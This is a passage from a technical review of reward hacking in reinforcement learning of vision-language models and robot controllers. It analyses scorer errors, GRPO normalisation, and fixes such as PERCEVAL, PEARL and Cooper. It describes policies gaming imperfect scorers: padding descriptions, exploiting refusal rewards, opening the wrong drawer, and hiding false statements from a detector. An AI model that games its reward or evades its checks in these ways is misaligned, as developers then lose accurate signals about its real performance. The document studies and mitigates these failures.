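Yao and colleagues also tested an unrealistic reward that favored refusals whatever the question. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 for a response with only "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else. They used it to train 2B, 4B and 8B models with GRPO and two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO.

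The hacking rate was 48% to 53% for GRPO and 67% to 68% for RLOO. For DAPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO as the safest choice when developers don't know how reliable the reward is.

They attribute GRPO's result to its normalisation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which dampens an extreme reward. RLOO only subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. If one response in a group of eight finds the 5-point sentence and the others earn −1, its advantage is 6 with RLOO and 2.65 with GRPO.

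With a perception reward between 0 and 1, the effect can reverse. In the earlier group of seven accurate descriptions and one padded one, RLOO would give the padded description an advantage of only 0.1, while GRPO would give it 2.65. The 2B model's reward also rose most slowly with GRPO, so the model may have hacked less with GRPO only because it had made less progress towards the same outcome. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would help to settle this.

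### Did a better verifier reduce hacking?

The evidence-aware reward was meant to improve on the answer-aware one by checking what the policy said about the image, but it did slightly worse at all four model sizes. Each difference is only seven to eleven of the 320 questions and could be chance, though all four are in the same direction. On the test with uncertain questions, the gap for the 2B model was larger, at 36.7% against 30.6%.

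The formula may explain this. If $k$ of the $n$ listed items appear in the response, they add $0.75\sqrt{k/n}$ points. A typical list has 19 items, so the first one mentioned adds 0.17 points and the second adds 0.07, whether or not the response describes them correctly. The penalty also does not depend on meaning. If the list includes the words "blue", "van", "red" and "car", a response can swap the colours of the two vehicles without penalty. Adding a correct detail in unlisted words lowers the reward.

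Yao and colleagues then replaced the word matching with a VLM judge, which graded each response as grounded in the image, partially grounded or not grounded. This lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that a reliable verifier reduces hacking and an unreliable one increases it.

The conclusion is plausible, and Perception-R1's worse results with smaller judges are consistent with it. But the experiments tested word matching on safety questions and the VLM judge on questions about charts. The policy hacks at very different rates on the two tasks, starting at 25.5% and 10.0%. Yao and colleagues write that they varied only the verifier, although the judge's single grade also replaced the penalty for unlisted words. A fair test would use both verifiers on the same questions.

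The chart result also lacks an independent oracle. According to one appendix, the oracle, Qwen3-VL-235B, never took part in training, but according to another, the same model was the judge that supplied the grounding reward for charts. The main text confirms that the model had both roles, and the appendices describe no other oracle for charts. Some of the 1.5-percentage-point fall may therefore come from responses that exploit errors the model makes in both roles. The two roles use different prompts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

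Another chart experiment used a more objective measure, the accuracy of the final answer. When the reward depended only on the response's format, the reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold.

### A robot that earned reward without finishing its task

In a robot simulator, a program can check whether the robot has completed its task by reading the position of every object. Researchers can therefore compare a VLM's reward with the true outcome without relying on another model. The policy trained in these experiments is a robot controller, which outputs movements instead of text. Only the scorer is a VLM or a reward model built on one. The controller's movements also change the images the scorer receives, whereas the images in VLM training are fixed.

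Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. A frozen VLM returned a reward of 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 otherwise. Over five runs, the average reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. In this demonstration, the VLM gave a reward at every time step, so the controller could be rewarded repeatedly for a position that the VLM misclassified as success. In their other experiments, the robot received one reward at the end of each attempt.

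They also tested the scorer, Qwen3-VL-8B, on short clips from expert demonstrations. It rewarded 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg, but only 0.6% of those in which it was. The scorer was therefore unreliable even on expert behaviour, and would rarely have rewarded a controller that had learned the task. These errors are enough to explain why training failed, without any change in the policy, though some later behaviour may have misled the scorer even more.

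Their method, Demo2Reward, improves the scorer's instructions before training. A second VLM receives a few labelled demonstrations and examples of the scorer's mistakes, and rewrites the instruction. The new version replaces the old one if it has a higher value of

$$\text{TNR}+0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that correctly earn nothing and TPR is the share of finished clips that earn a reward. The small weight makes avoiding false rewards far more important than recognising every success.

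| Task | Finished clips rewarded, before → after | Unfinished clips rewarded, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Can into a container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Square nut on a square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

The zeros are probably optimistic, because Gumbsch and colleagues calculated them on the same few demonstrations they used to choose the instruction. But the new instructions also led to better controllers. On the square-nut task, the controller succeeded more often even though the scorer now recognised fewer real successes. Across four tasks in another simulator, the success rate rose by up to 40%. Using a 32-billion-parameter VLM as the scorer instead did not substantially help and sometimes made the results worse.

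The scorer stayed frozen throughout training in all these runs, so much of the damage from the original scorer was avoidable without letting it adapt to the policy.

### More correct drawers and more wrong ones

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, studied a less obvious failure, in which a robot pulls the wrong drawer. The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The simulator counted an attempt as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt was a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open.

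The main scorer was Robometer, a frozen reward model that estimates the probability of success from the instruction and eight frames of video. Luo and colleagues also trained controllers with rewards from a second model, RoboReward-8B, and from the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Every training run started from the same controller, which succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

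| Training reward | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Training with Robometer as the reward produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than training with the simulator's measure (95% interval ±3.8 points). Everything else was the same, so the reward caused the increase.

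A developer who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that training worked. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the true objective. If pulling the wrong drawer is no worse than any other failure, training improved performance on the true objective, though less than it could have. But performance may have fallen if pulling the wrong drawer is much worse than other failures, as opening the wrong medicine cabinet would be.

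The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues tested controllers trained in simulation, making 120 attempts per reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the original controller to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure.

### Why both outcomes became more common

The exponential formula from the earlier worked example explains these results. Let $c$ be a type of outcome, such as a wrong-object failure, and $p_\beta(c)$ its share under the best policy for a KL penalty of $\beta$. As $1/\beta$ rises from zero, so that optimisation is still weak,

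$$\frac{d\log p_\beta(c)}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common during training if its average score is above the average for all attempts, even if successes score higher. Robometer gave the original controller's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61. The average for all attempts was 0.32, because most attempts achieved little and scored about 0.18. Training replaced these attempts with ones that opened a drawer, whether or not it was the correct one.

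Robometer's overall accuracy masked how poorly it distinguished successes from wrong-object failures. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-object failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise.

Robometer's scores seem to depend on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with an instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than the others (0.75 against 0.60). With an instruction to pick up a cup, all the scores fell to almost zero.

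Another experiment trained only a selector, which chose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that steer the frozen controller's movements. In one run with GRPO and rewards from Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. A second run had a similar result. Here stronger optimisation did reduce success, as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments with text.

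Unlike those text experiments, this version also shows whether severe hacking requires a new kind of behaviour. The selector could change only how often each of the 24 sequences occurred, and the original selector had already used them all equally often. Severe hacking therefore required no new kind of behaviour, only errors that the scorer already made on the original controller's attempts.

### Predicting the failure before training

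If the scorer's existing errors determine what training amplifies, the original policy's behavior should be enough to predict the result. Luo and colleagues propose running that policy, labeling the outcome of each attempt, scoring the attempts and comparing the average scores for each type of outcome. They predict that wrong-object failures will increase if these failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace.

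They tested this on a second task, in which the robot had to place a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. Robometer tended to give higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two starting positions. They predicted more wrong stacks when a nearly identical red decoy started in that position, and training raised the rate from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase when the cubes swapped places, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Across both tasks, their predictions were right for all nine sets of runs, though they made two of the predictions after training.

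They also changed the reward to remove the credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place in the simulator, rendered the video again and scored the new frames with Robometer. On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Training on this reward raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's measure. Rendering the video again without moving the objects back did not help.

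This repair needs a simulator, but the check before training could also work for a VLM that writes text. Developers could label a sample of its descriptions as accurate, vague or confidently wrong, and compare the average score of each group. If confidently wrong descriptions scored above the overall average, reinforcement learning would probably produce more of them, even if accurate ones became more common too. But Luo and colleagues tested the idea only on robots, and a small sample of descriptions can miss rare errors.

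### Did the scorer become less reliable during training?

Neither robotics study tracks the scorer's accuracy from checkpoint to checkpoint. Gumbsch and colleagues tabulated it on demonstrations, before training began. Luo and colleagues measured outcomes and scores at several points in a second set of drawer runs, which started from a different controller and used Robometer as the reward:

| Training iteration | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
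|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 points | +0.7 points |
| 20 | +3.1 points | +2.0 points |
| 30 | +6.2 points | +2.7 points |
| 40 | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |

Both outcomes increased from the first checkpoint onwards. Stopping earlier would have meant fewer wrong-object failures but also fewer successes.

For these runs, they also report how often Robometer scored a random success higher than a random wrong-object failure. It did so 36.5% of the time for the initial controller and 40.1% of the time for the controllers trained on Robometer. Both figures are worse than the 50% expected by chance, and the rise is well within the uncertainty of the first. Robometer was already poor at this distinction before the runs, and there is no sign that it became worse.

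This is close to the comparison of early and late responses that would test the claim in Vision-SR1's first abstract. However, the initial controller had already trained on both reward models, so the first measurement doesn't show how a policy behaves before training on such rewards. The main experiment used a controller that initially had no such training, and the figure there was 54% at the start and 58% over a larger set of attempts, most of them from trained controllers.

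The comparison also covers only one kind of mistake, but it is direct evidence that a frozen visual scorer can cause a growing failure without becoming less accurate. Retraining the scorer alongside the policy would help in such a case only if the new data taught it to tell the drawers apart.

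## Limiting how much the scorer can influence the update

Developers can assume that a fixed scorer will make mistakes and limit how much those mistakes change the policy. A KL penalty restrains every change to the policy, good or bad, and in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments it did not measurably improve the gold score. Other methods restrict only the scorer's influence by limiting which words it can affect, which questions the policy learns from, or how much its score counts.

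GRPO can cancel a limit on the reward because it rescales rewards within each group. A limit on the advantage keeps its effect because it is applied after the rescaling.

### Penalising only the false statements

PERCEVAL, the scorer in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, marks false passages in a response instead of grading the whole response. To build its training data, the developers chose questions that mostly involve finding small objects in large images. Off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-VL models wrote three responses to each question, and a stronger model, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro, checked the claims in each response against the image. The developers then fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters to reproduce these checks.

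During reinforcement learning, PERCEVAL receives the image, the question and the policy's response. It returns either a statement that the response is correct or a list of false passages, quoted word for word. A program finds each quotation in the response by exact match and sets $m_{i,t}=1$ for its tokens and 0 for all others. The advantage of token $t$ in response $i$ then becomes

$$\hat A'_{i,t}=\hat A_i-\alpha\, m_{i,t}\,|\hat A_i|$$

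where $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. Because of the absolute value, the change is always downwards. Suppose that two responses both state falsely that a blue truck is to the left of a white car, and only one of them reaches the correct answer.

| Response | Advantage of the other words | Advantage of the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | +0.9 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1.1 |

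Training still reinforces the false statement in the correct response, only 10% less than before. If a share $p$ of the responses with this statement reach the correct answer, and all advantages are +1 or −1, the statement's average advantage is

$$p(1-\alpha)-(1-p)(1+\alpha)=2p-1-\alpha$$

This is negative when $p$ is below $(1+\alpha)/2$. Plain GRPO discourages the statement when $p$ is below 0.50. PERCEVAL raises that threshold only to 0.55, so a false statement that usually accompanies correct answers will still become more common.

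PERCEVAL's mistakes also do limited damage, because they can change an advantage by at most a tenth and can never reverse its sign. If every response in a group receives the same answer reward, all the advantages are zero and PERCEVAL has no effect. In Perception-R1, the judge's verdicts would determine the whole update for such a group. Padding a response doesn't help the policy either, because PERCEVAL doesn't reward any statement. Being vague might help, since PERCEVAL never penalises an omission, although the policy still needs enough detail to answer the question.

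On V\*, a visual search benchmark, the 3B policy scored 83.25 with PERCEVAL and 80.10 with plain GRPO. The 7B policy scored 86.39 with PERCEVAL and 84.29 with plain GRPO. V\* has only 191 images, so these gains amount to six and four questions. Most other scores also rose, including MathVision by about three points at both sizes, even though PERCEVAL intervened only on perception questions. The 3B policy's BLINK score fell slightly (from 49.13 to 48.75), as did the 7B policy's ChartQA score (from 85.16 to 84.44).

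A stronger penalty made the 3B policy worse:

| Benchmark | Plain GRPO (α = 0) | α = 0.03 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 80.10 | 81.68 | 83.25 | 78.53 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.17 | 63.09 | 64.92 | 61.78 |
| MathVision | 23.36 | 22.70 | 26.32 | 22.04 |
| ChartQA | 83.32 | 84.44 | 85.04 | 84.56 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.3, three of the four scores were below those of plain GRPO. PERCEVAL's developers attribute this to the harmless words inside the marked passages, which receive the same penalty as the false ones. That is plausible but untested, and a larger $\alpha$ would also increase the harm from passages that PERCEVAL marks wrongly. The developers chose 0.1 by comparing scores on these same benchmarks, so the gains they report for it are probably somewhat optimistic. The scores also seem to vary for reasons other than $\alpha$. What appears to be the same setting scores 85.04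 on ChartQA in this comparison and 86.48 in the main results.

### What a plateau in flagged responses can show

The developers also tested for reward hacking by plotting the share of training responses in which PERCEVAL found a false statement. The share fell at first and then levelled off. They argue that this plateau confirms genuine improvement without significant hacking, because a continuing fall would have suggested that the policy was learning to deceive PERCEVAL.

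The problem is that PERCEVAL itself supplies the curve. Let $h$ be the share of responses that contain a false statement, $d$ the share of those that PERCEVAL flags, and $f$ the share of accurate responses that it flags by mistake. The plotted share is

$$F=hd+(1-h)f$$

Very different values of $h$ and $d$ can give the same $F$. In this invented example, PERCEVAL never flags an accurate response:

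| Stage | Contain a false statement | Flagged among those | Flagged overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Plateau after real improvement | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Plateau after exploitation | 50% | 40% | 20% |

In the last row, the policy makes as many false statements as before but has learned to make half of the detectable ones in a form that PERCEVAL misses. The curve could then level off because the policy has disguised all the errors it can easily disguise, or because the penalty has weakened. The penalty shrinks with the advantages and disappears when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

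A continuing fall in the curve wouldn't prove hacking either, because a policy that isn't hacking the reward might also keep improving. If PERCEVAL flags some accurate responses, the curve would level off above zero even for a policy that made no errors.

People could measure $h$ and $d$ separately by labeling responses from several points in training without seeing PERCEVAL's marks. In the example, 100 responses from late in training would usually be enough to tell whether 25% or 50% contained a false statement. If $d$ had fallen, people could also use the labels to identify which false statements PERCEVAL had started to miss.

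The benchmark scores depend mainly on stored correct answers, so they provide some independent evidence. The gains make it unlikely that the policy learned only to deceive PERCEVAL. But they don't measure how many false statements remain in the policy's reasoning, which the plateau is supposed to show.

A stronger verifier could replace some of the human labelling, and its verdicts could also correct the training reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies such audits on a limited budget. If the verifier checks each response with probability $p$, dividing the corrections by $p$ would normally make the average correction the same as in a full audit, but this fails in GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, a response that the audit catches can't receive an advantage below about −2.47, however large the correction. As the correction grows, the advantages of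 all the other responses approach +0.35, including those of hacks that the audit didn't check. Auditing a whole group and scaling up the change in its advantages after normalisation avoids the problem.

### Learning less from questions the policy can't see

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* introduces PEARL, in which GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of sub-questions about the image in each training problem before training starts. The sub-questions have short answers, such as a number or a label, so a simple rule can check the policy's answers. GPT-4.1 therefore never judges the policy's responses, and the policy can exploit GPT-4.1's mistakes only if they are in the stored questions or answers.

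For each problem, the policy first answers the whole checklist five times, without reasoning. The average share of correct answers, $\bar R_p$, then affects training on the problem itself:

1. If $\bar R_p=0$, the policy skips the problem.
2. If $\bar R_p>0$, the policy writes five solutions, and a program rewards correct final answers as usual.
3. The algorithm multiplies the advantage of every solution by $\min(\bar R_p,\,0.5)$.
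4. The policy also learns from its checklist answers, through a separate GRPO objective with a weight of 0.1.

The gate in step 1 is very easy to pass, because only one of the 20 answers to the four sub-questions has to be correct. A policy that guessed each answer independently with a 10% chance of success would pass 88% of the time. The multiplier limits the scorer's influence more, since it shrinks the advantages to a twentieth of their size when only one of the 20 answers is correct. It is applied after the normalisation, so GRPO doesn't cancel it.

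However, all five solutions to a problem share the same multiplier. If $\bar R_p=0.3$, a sound solution and a lucky guess that each had an advantage of +1 both end up with +0.3. PEARL makes the policy learn more slowly from images it reads badly, but doesn't separate solutions based on a correct reading of the image from those that aren't. It also doesn't check that the solutions use the same reading of the image as the checklist answers. The policy could answer the sub-questions correctly and still misread the diagram, or ignore it, when solving the problem.

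The developers added the parts in sequence to GRPO training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training | MathVerse | LogicVista | WeMath | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.4 | 47.9 | 40.9 | 44.2 |
| With checklist training | 47.6 | 50.2 | 44.1 | 45.8 |
| Also with new filtering and no KL penalty | 47.8 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 46.7 |
| Also with the gate and the multiplier | 50.8 | 51.9 | 45.5 | 47.9 |

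The gate and the multiplier together raised the average by 1.2 points, but the LogicVista score fell by 2.1. Because the developers added both in one step, their separate effects are unknown. When they set the weight of the checklist objective to zero in another comparison, the average was only 44.8. Restricting what the policy learns from therefore seems to help little unless training also teaches it to answer the sub-questions.

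When the sub-questions came from a detailed description of the image, the checklist was longer and covered more of the image, but the average fell to 45.5. This may be because the multiplier then depends partly on details that the problem doesn't require.

The best evidence that PEARL improves perception beyond the checklist is an analysis of errors on WeMath. Plain GRPO reduced reasoning errors but barely changed the number of perception errors, while PEARL reduced both.

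### Trusting a reward model less when it favours wrong answers

*SophiaVL-R1* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained reward model and adjusts its weight for each question. The reward model scores the quality of the policy's reasoning from 0 to 1, regardless of the final answer. The score covers misread images as well as faulty logic and repetition, so it is broader than a perception reward.

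Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote 470,331 responses during an earlier GRPO run, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored them. After filtering, 156,703 of these responses became the training data for a 3B reward model. Unlike PERCEVAL's training data, they show how a policy writes during reinforcement learning, which should reduce the effect of distribution shift. But that policy had not yet trained against this reward model, so the responses contain no attempts to exploit it.

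For each question, let $\mu_c$ be the average reasoning score of the responses with correct answers and $\mu_w$ the average for those with wrong answers. The *trust weight* is

$$\gamma=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\mu_c\ge\mu_w\\ e^{\mu_c-\mu_w} & \text{if }\mu_c<\mu_w\end{cases}$$

If the correct responses average 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.9, then $\gamma=e^{-0.3}\approx0.74$. The total reward for response $i$ at step $s$ of $T$ is

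$$R_i=R_i^{o}+0.3\,\gamma\,e^{-s/T}R_i^{t}$$

where $R_i^{o}$ is the answer reward and $R_i^{t}$ the reasoning score. The factor $e^{-s/T}$ gradually reduces the influence of the reasoning score, a process known as annealing. With full trust, the weight falls from 0.3 to 0.11 over the run. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ can't go below 0.37, so the smallest possible weight is about 0.04. The reward model therefore never loses its influence completely.

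| Training of the 7B policy | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 83.4 |
| Reasoning score, no trust weight or annealing | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 82.6 |
| Reasoning score with annealing only | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| Both, but an untrained reward model | 68.4 | 47.9 | 57.0 | 84.0 |
| Full method | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 85.4 |

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, using the reasoning score without either safeguard made the policy worse than plain GRPO on five of seven benchmarks. With both safeguards, the policy beat plain GRPO on all seven. Limiting the scorer's influence also mattered more than training it, since an untrained reward model with the safeguards did better than the trained one without them on six of the seven.

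The trust weight's contribution is less clear. It added 1.1 points on MathVista and 1.7 on MMBench. But when Fan and colleagues reduced the weight linearly over the same range instead of exponentially, the policy scored 1.1 and 1.3 points lower. The two schedules never differ by more than about 8% of the starting weight, so much of the difference in scores could be random variation between runs. Fan and colleagues didn't try a smaller constant weight, which would show whether the weight needs to decline at all.

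The trust weight detects a reward model that scores wrong answers above right ones, but not one whose scores are unrelated to quality. Suppose the reward model gives higher scores for a confident tone, and the policy's right and wrong answers sound equally confident. The two averages are then equal, $\gamma$ is 1, and the reward model keeps its full influence over tone.

The trust weight $\gamma$ can also fall when a reward model scores reasoning accurately. If the correct answers are lucky guesses and the wrong ones contain sound reasoning apart from an arithmetic slip, a good reward model will score the wrong answers higher, which lowers $\gamma$. The weight therefore relies on the assumption that correct answers reflect better reasoning, which the reasoning score was supposed to correct.

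### When normalisation cancels the weight

When a group contains both right and wrong answers, SophiaVL-R1's annealing reduces the influence of the reasoning score, as intended. For example, if two correct responses have reasoning scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two wrong ones have the same scores, the advantages of the correct responses differ by 0.35 at the start of training but by only 0.13 at the end.

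However, when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the annealing factor and the trust weight both cancel out, as the weight of the perception reward does in Perception-R1. The reward model then determines the update for these groups throughout training.

Gwak and Ritter (2026) note the same effect for a text model in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. Their extra reward can change the total reward by at most 0.05, but its coefficient approximately cancels when all the answers in a group agree.

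*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how harmful this can be in experiments with text agents. The agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and earned a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts' total rewards differed mostly because of this extra reward. Training with extra-reward coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. The agents had settled into situations where they could predict almost every observation, instead of finishing the task.

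Gradually reducing the coefficient did not prevent the collapse, but removing the reward entirely early on did. Removing only the division by the standard deviation also brought performance back to the level reached without the extra reward. These agents failed far more often than a VLM does on ordinary image questions, and their predictions were scored by a rule rather than a model. SophiaVL-R1 itself improved, so the effect need not cause a collapse, but it does mean the reward formula understates the reward model's influence.

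*MO-GRPO* (2025) normalises each reward separately because GRPO otherwise favours whichever reward varies most within a group. This gives each reward equal influence, which is sensible when they are equally reliable but lets a weak perception scorer affect the update as much as the answer check. PEARL also normalises its two rewards separately, but it multiplies the perception part by 0.1 afterwards, so normalisation doesn't cancel the weight.

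### Separating bad seeing from bad thinking

PERCEVAL can only lower the advantage of a description, but the credit assignment method in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* can also protect a good description when the final answer is wrong.

The policy writes its observations about the image and its reasoning in separate blocks. A text-only reader, Qwen2.5-14B, receives the question and the observations. The perception reward $R_P$ is 1 if the reader answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the answer reward plus $0.3R_P$, and the advantage $A$ is the total minus the group's mean. $A$ isn't divided by the standard deviation, so the weight of 0.3 doesn't cancel.

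If the final answer is wrong, the tokens in the observation blocks receive a different advantage from the rest:

$$A_{\text{obs}}=\begin{cases}A+0.2\,|A| & \text{if }R_P=1\\ A-0.2\,|A| & \text{if }R_P=0\end{cases}$$

For the earlier example of four responses to a question about a diagram, the rule gives these values, assuming that the reader succeeds only with correct observations:

| Response | Total reward | Advantage of the reasoning | Advantage of the observations |
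|---|---|---|---|
| Reads correctly, answers correctly | 1.3 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Misreads, guesses correctly | 1.0 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Reads correctly, slips in the arithmetic | 0.3 | −0.35 | −0.28 |
| Misreads, answers wrongly | 0 | −0.65 | −0.78 |

The rule reduces the penalty for the correct observations in the third response but doesn't remove it. The rule applies only to wrong answers, so it doesn't affect the lucky guess. The false observations in the lucky guess still receive a positive advantage, though a smaller one than the observations in the sound solution.

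The ablation suggests that the extra rule helps. Accuracy on V\* was 79.7 with the answer reward alone, 83.1 with the perception reward added and 86.6 with the full rule. On InfoVQA, which tests how well models read infographics, the scores were 82.3, 84.3 and 87.0. The method made little difference to scores on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning, and the MathVista score fell slightly, from 74.4 to 73.8.

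The developers also compared the reader's judgments with people's, a check missing from PERCEVAL's plateau test. Three annotators judged whether the observations in each of 979 samples were enough to deduce the correct answer. The reader agreed with their majority verdict 86.3% of the time. It wrongly rejected observations in 9.2% of all samples and wrongly accepted them in 4.5%, so the developers describe its errors as mainly conservative.

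The annotators judged 640 observations sufficient and 339 insufficient. The reader rejected 90 of the sufficient ones (14%) and accepted 44 of the insufficient ones (13%), so its error rate was about the same for both. The developers report one figure for the whole sample and don't compare early and late training.

The annotators did not see the image, so they judged whether the observations were sufficient, not whether they were true. Like the reader, they could therefore accept observations that contain a guessed answer. Limiting the observations to about 800 tokens discourages long lists of guesses but does not discourage inventing a single sentence.

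## Retraining the scorer alongside the policy

Limiting a scorer's influence leaves its mistakes in place. Developers can instead try to correct them during training, which is the most direct way to address distribution shift. They collect responses from the current policy, label them, retrain the scorer on the labels and continue training the policy against the new version. They repeat this cycle because the policy keeps changing.

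Sampling from the current policy makes it easier to find the scorer errors that the policy exploits. In the earlier worked example, padded descriptions made up 1% of the responses at the start but 11% at $\beta=0.05$. A random sample of 100 responses would then contain about eleven padded descriptions instead of one, and retraining the scorer on correct labels for them would lower their scores.

### Where the new labels come from

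Suppose a scorer gives a false description a probability $p=0.9$ of being correct. With the usual cross-entropy loss, retraining on a label $t$ moves the score in proportion to $t-p$.

| Source of the label | Label $t$ | Push on the score, $t-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer's own probability | 0.9 | 0 |
| The scorer's own verdict, rounded to yes or no | 1 | +0.1 |
| A person who checks the image | 0 | −0.9 |

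Retraining brings the scorer closer to the true objective only if the labels contain information that the scorer lacks. Training the scorer on its own probabilities changes nothing, and training it on its own rounded verdicts makes its mistakes worse. The same model can still produce useful labels if it receives extra information, such as the correct answer.

People can supply that information, and so could the program that had access to the true score in the Atari experiments. Wang and colleagues describe how developers of language models have moved from human labels to labels from another language model, and then to "self-rewarding" systems in which the policy labels its own responses. These labels cost less but are less independent.

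Known answers are cheap and independent, but they only label the final answer.

### SPARK trains a judge without using it as a reward

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses known answers to train one VLM as both policy and judge. The model first answers questions about images in ordinary RLVR with GRPO. It then learns to judge using the same responses, by deciding whether a response is correct, picking the better of two, or correcting a wrong one, with labels that again come from the known answers.

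During testing, the model judges its own answer and tries again if it decides that the answer is wrong.

Liu and colleagues write that a more accurate judge gives the policy better gradients. However, the policy's reward still comes from comparing its answer with the known answer, not from the judge's verdicts. Learning to judge can therefore improve the policy only through the weights the two tasks share.

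| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average on mathematics | Average on judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| GRPO on answering | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| GRPO on judging | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| GRPO on both | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 |

SPARK improved the mathematics average by 9.7 points and the judging average by 12.1. But training only on answering also improved judging by 8 points. The judging exercises mattered more for a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its judging average fell from 45.3 to 44.4 when it trained only on answering, and rose to 57.3 with SPARK.

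SPARK's mathematics score also seems to include the second attempts during testing. When the model trained only on answering could also judge and retry its answers, its average rose from 55.2 to 56.6, which leaves SPARK about two points ahead. The untrained model fell from 49.1 to 39.9 when it could retry, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its frequent misjudgements.

None of these runs used a learned scorer as the reward, whether fixed or updated, so SPARK can't show whether updating a scorer reduces reward hacking. Its introduction says that a separately trained reward model lags behind the policy and that this leads to hacking, but it cites earlier work for this claim and doesn't test it.

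The labels would also be a poor basis for a perception reward. Some of the judging exercises include the full reasoning, but the label still depends on the final answer, so the judge learns to approve lucky guesses.

### Cooper compares a fixed reward model with an updated one

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that SPARK lacks, but on text-only mathematics. Its reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and estimates the probability that the policy's response is correct, given the problem and a reference answer. VerifyRM's training data consisted of 58,700 responses from 11 language models. For each response, a rule-based checker and another language model had agreed on whether it was correct.

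In each training step, the policy writes 16 responses to a problem, VerifyRM scores them and GRPO updates the policy. Cooper then updates VerifyRM on a pair of responses:

1. The positive example is one of the policy's new responses that the rule-based checker accepts.
2. For the negative example, an assistant language model rewrites that response so that it reaches a wrong answer. The checker has to reject the result.

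The update raises the score of the first response relative to the second. Hong and colleagues use the checker to choose positive examples because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In their test, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct (96%). It rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses, often because it couldn't extract an answer in an unusual format. About 28% of the responses it rejected were correct, so a policy response that fails the check would be an unreliable negative example.

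Two small models, trained on 10,000 problems, had these average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed VerifyRM | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated VerifyRM (Cooper) | 58.0 | 42.7 |

These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9 for Qwen with the fixed VerifyRM, which doesn't match its five scores and understates the damage.

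In the Qwen run with the fixed scorer, the reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 while accuracy on one benchmark fell sharply. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. Both runs started from the same policy and scorer, so this is strong evidence that updating a scorer can prevent severe hacking.

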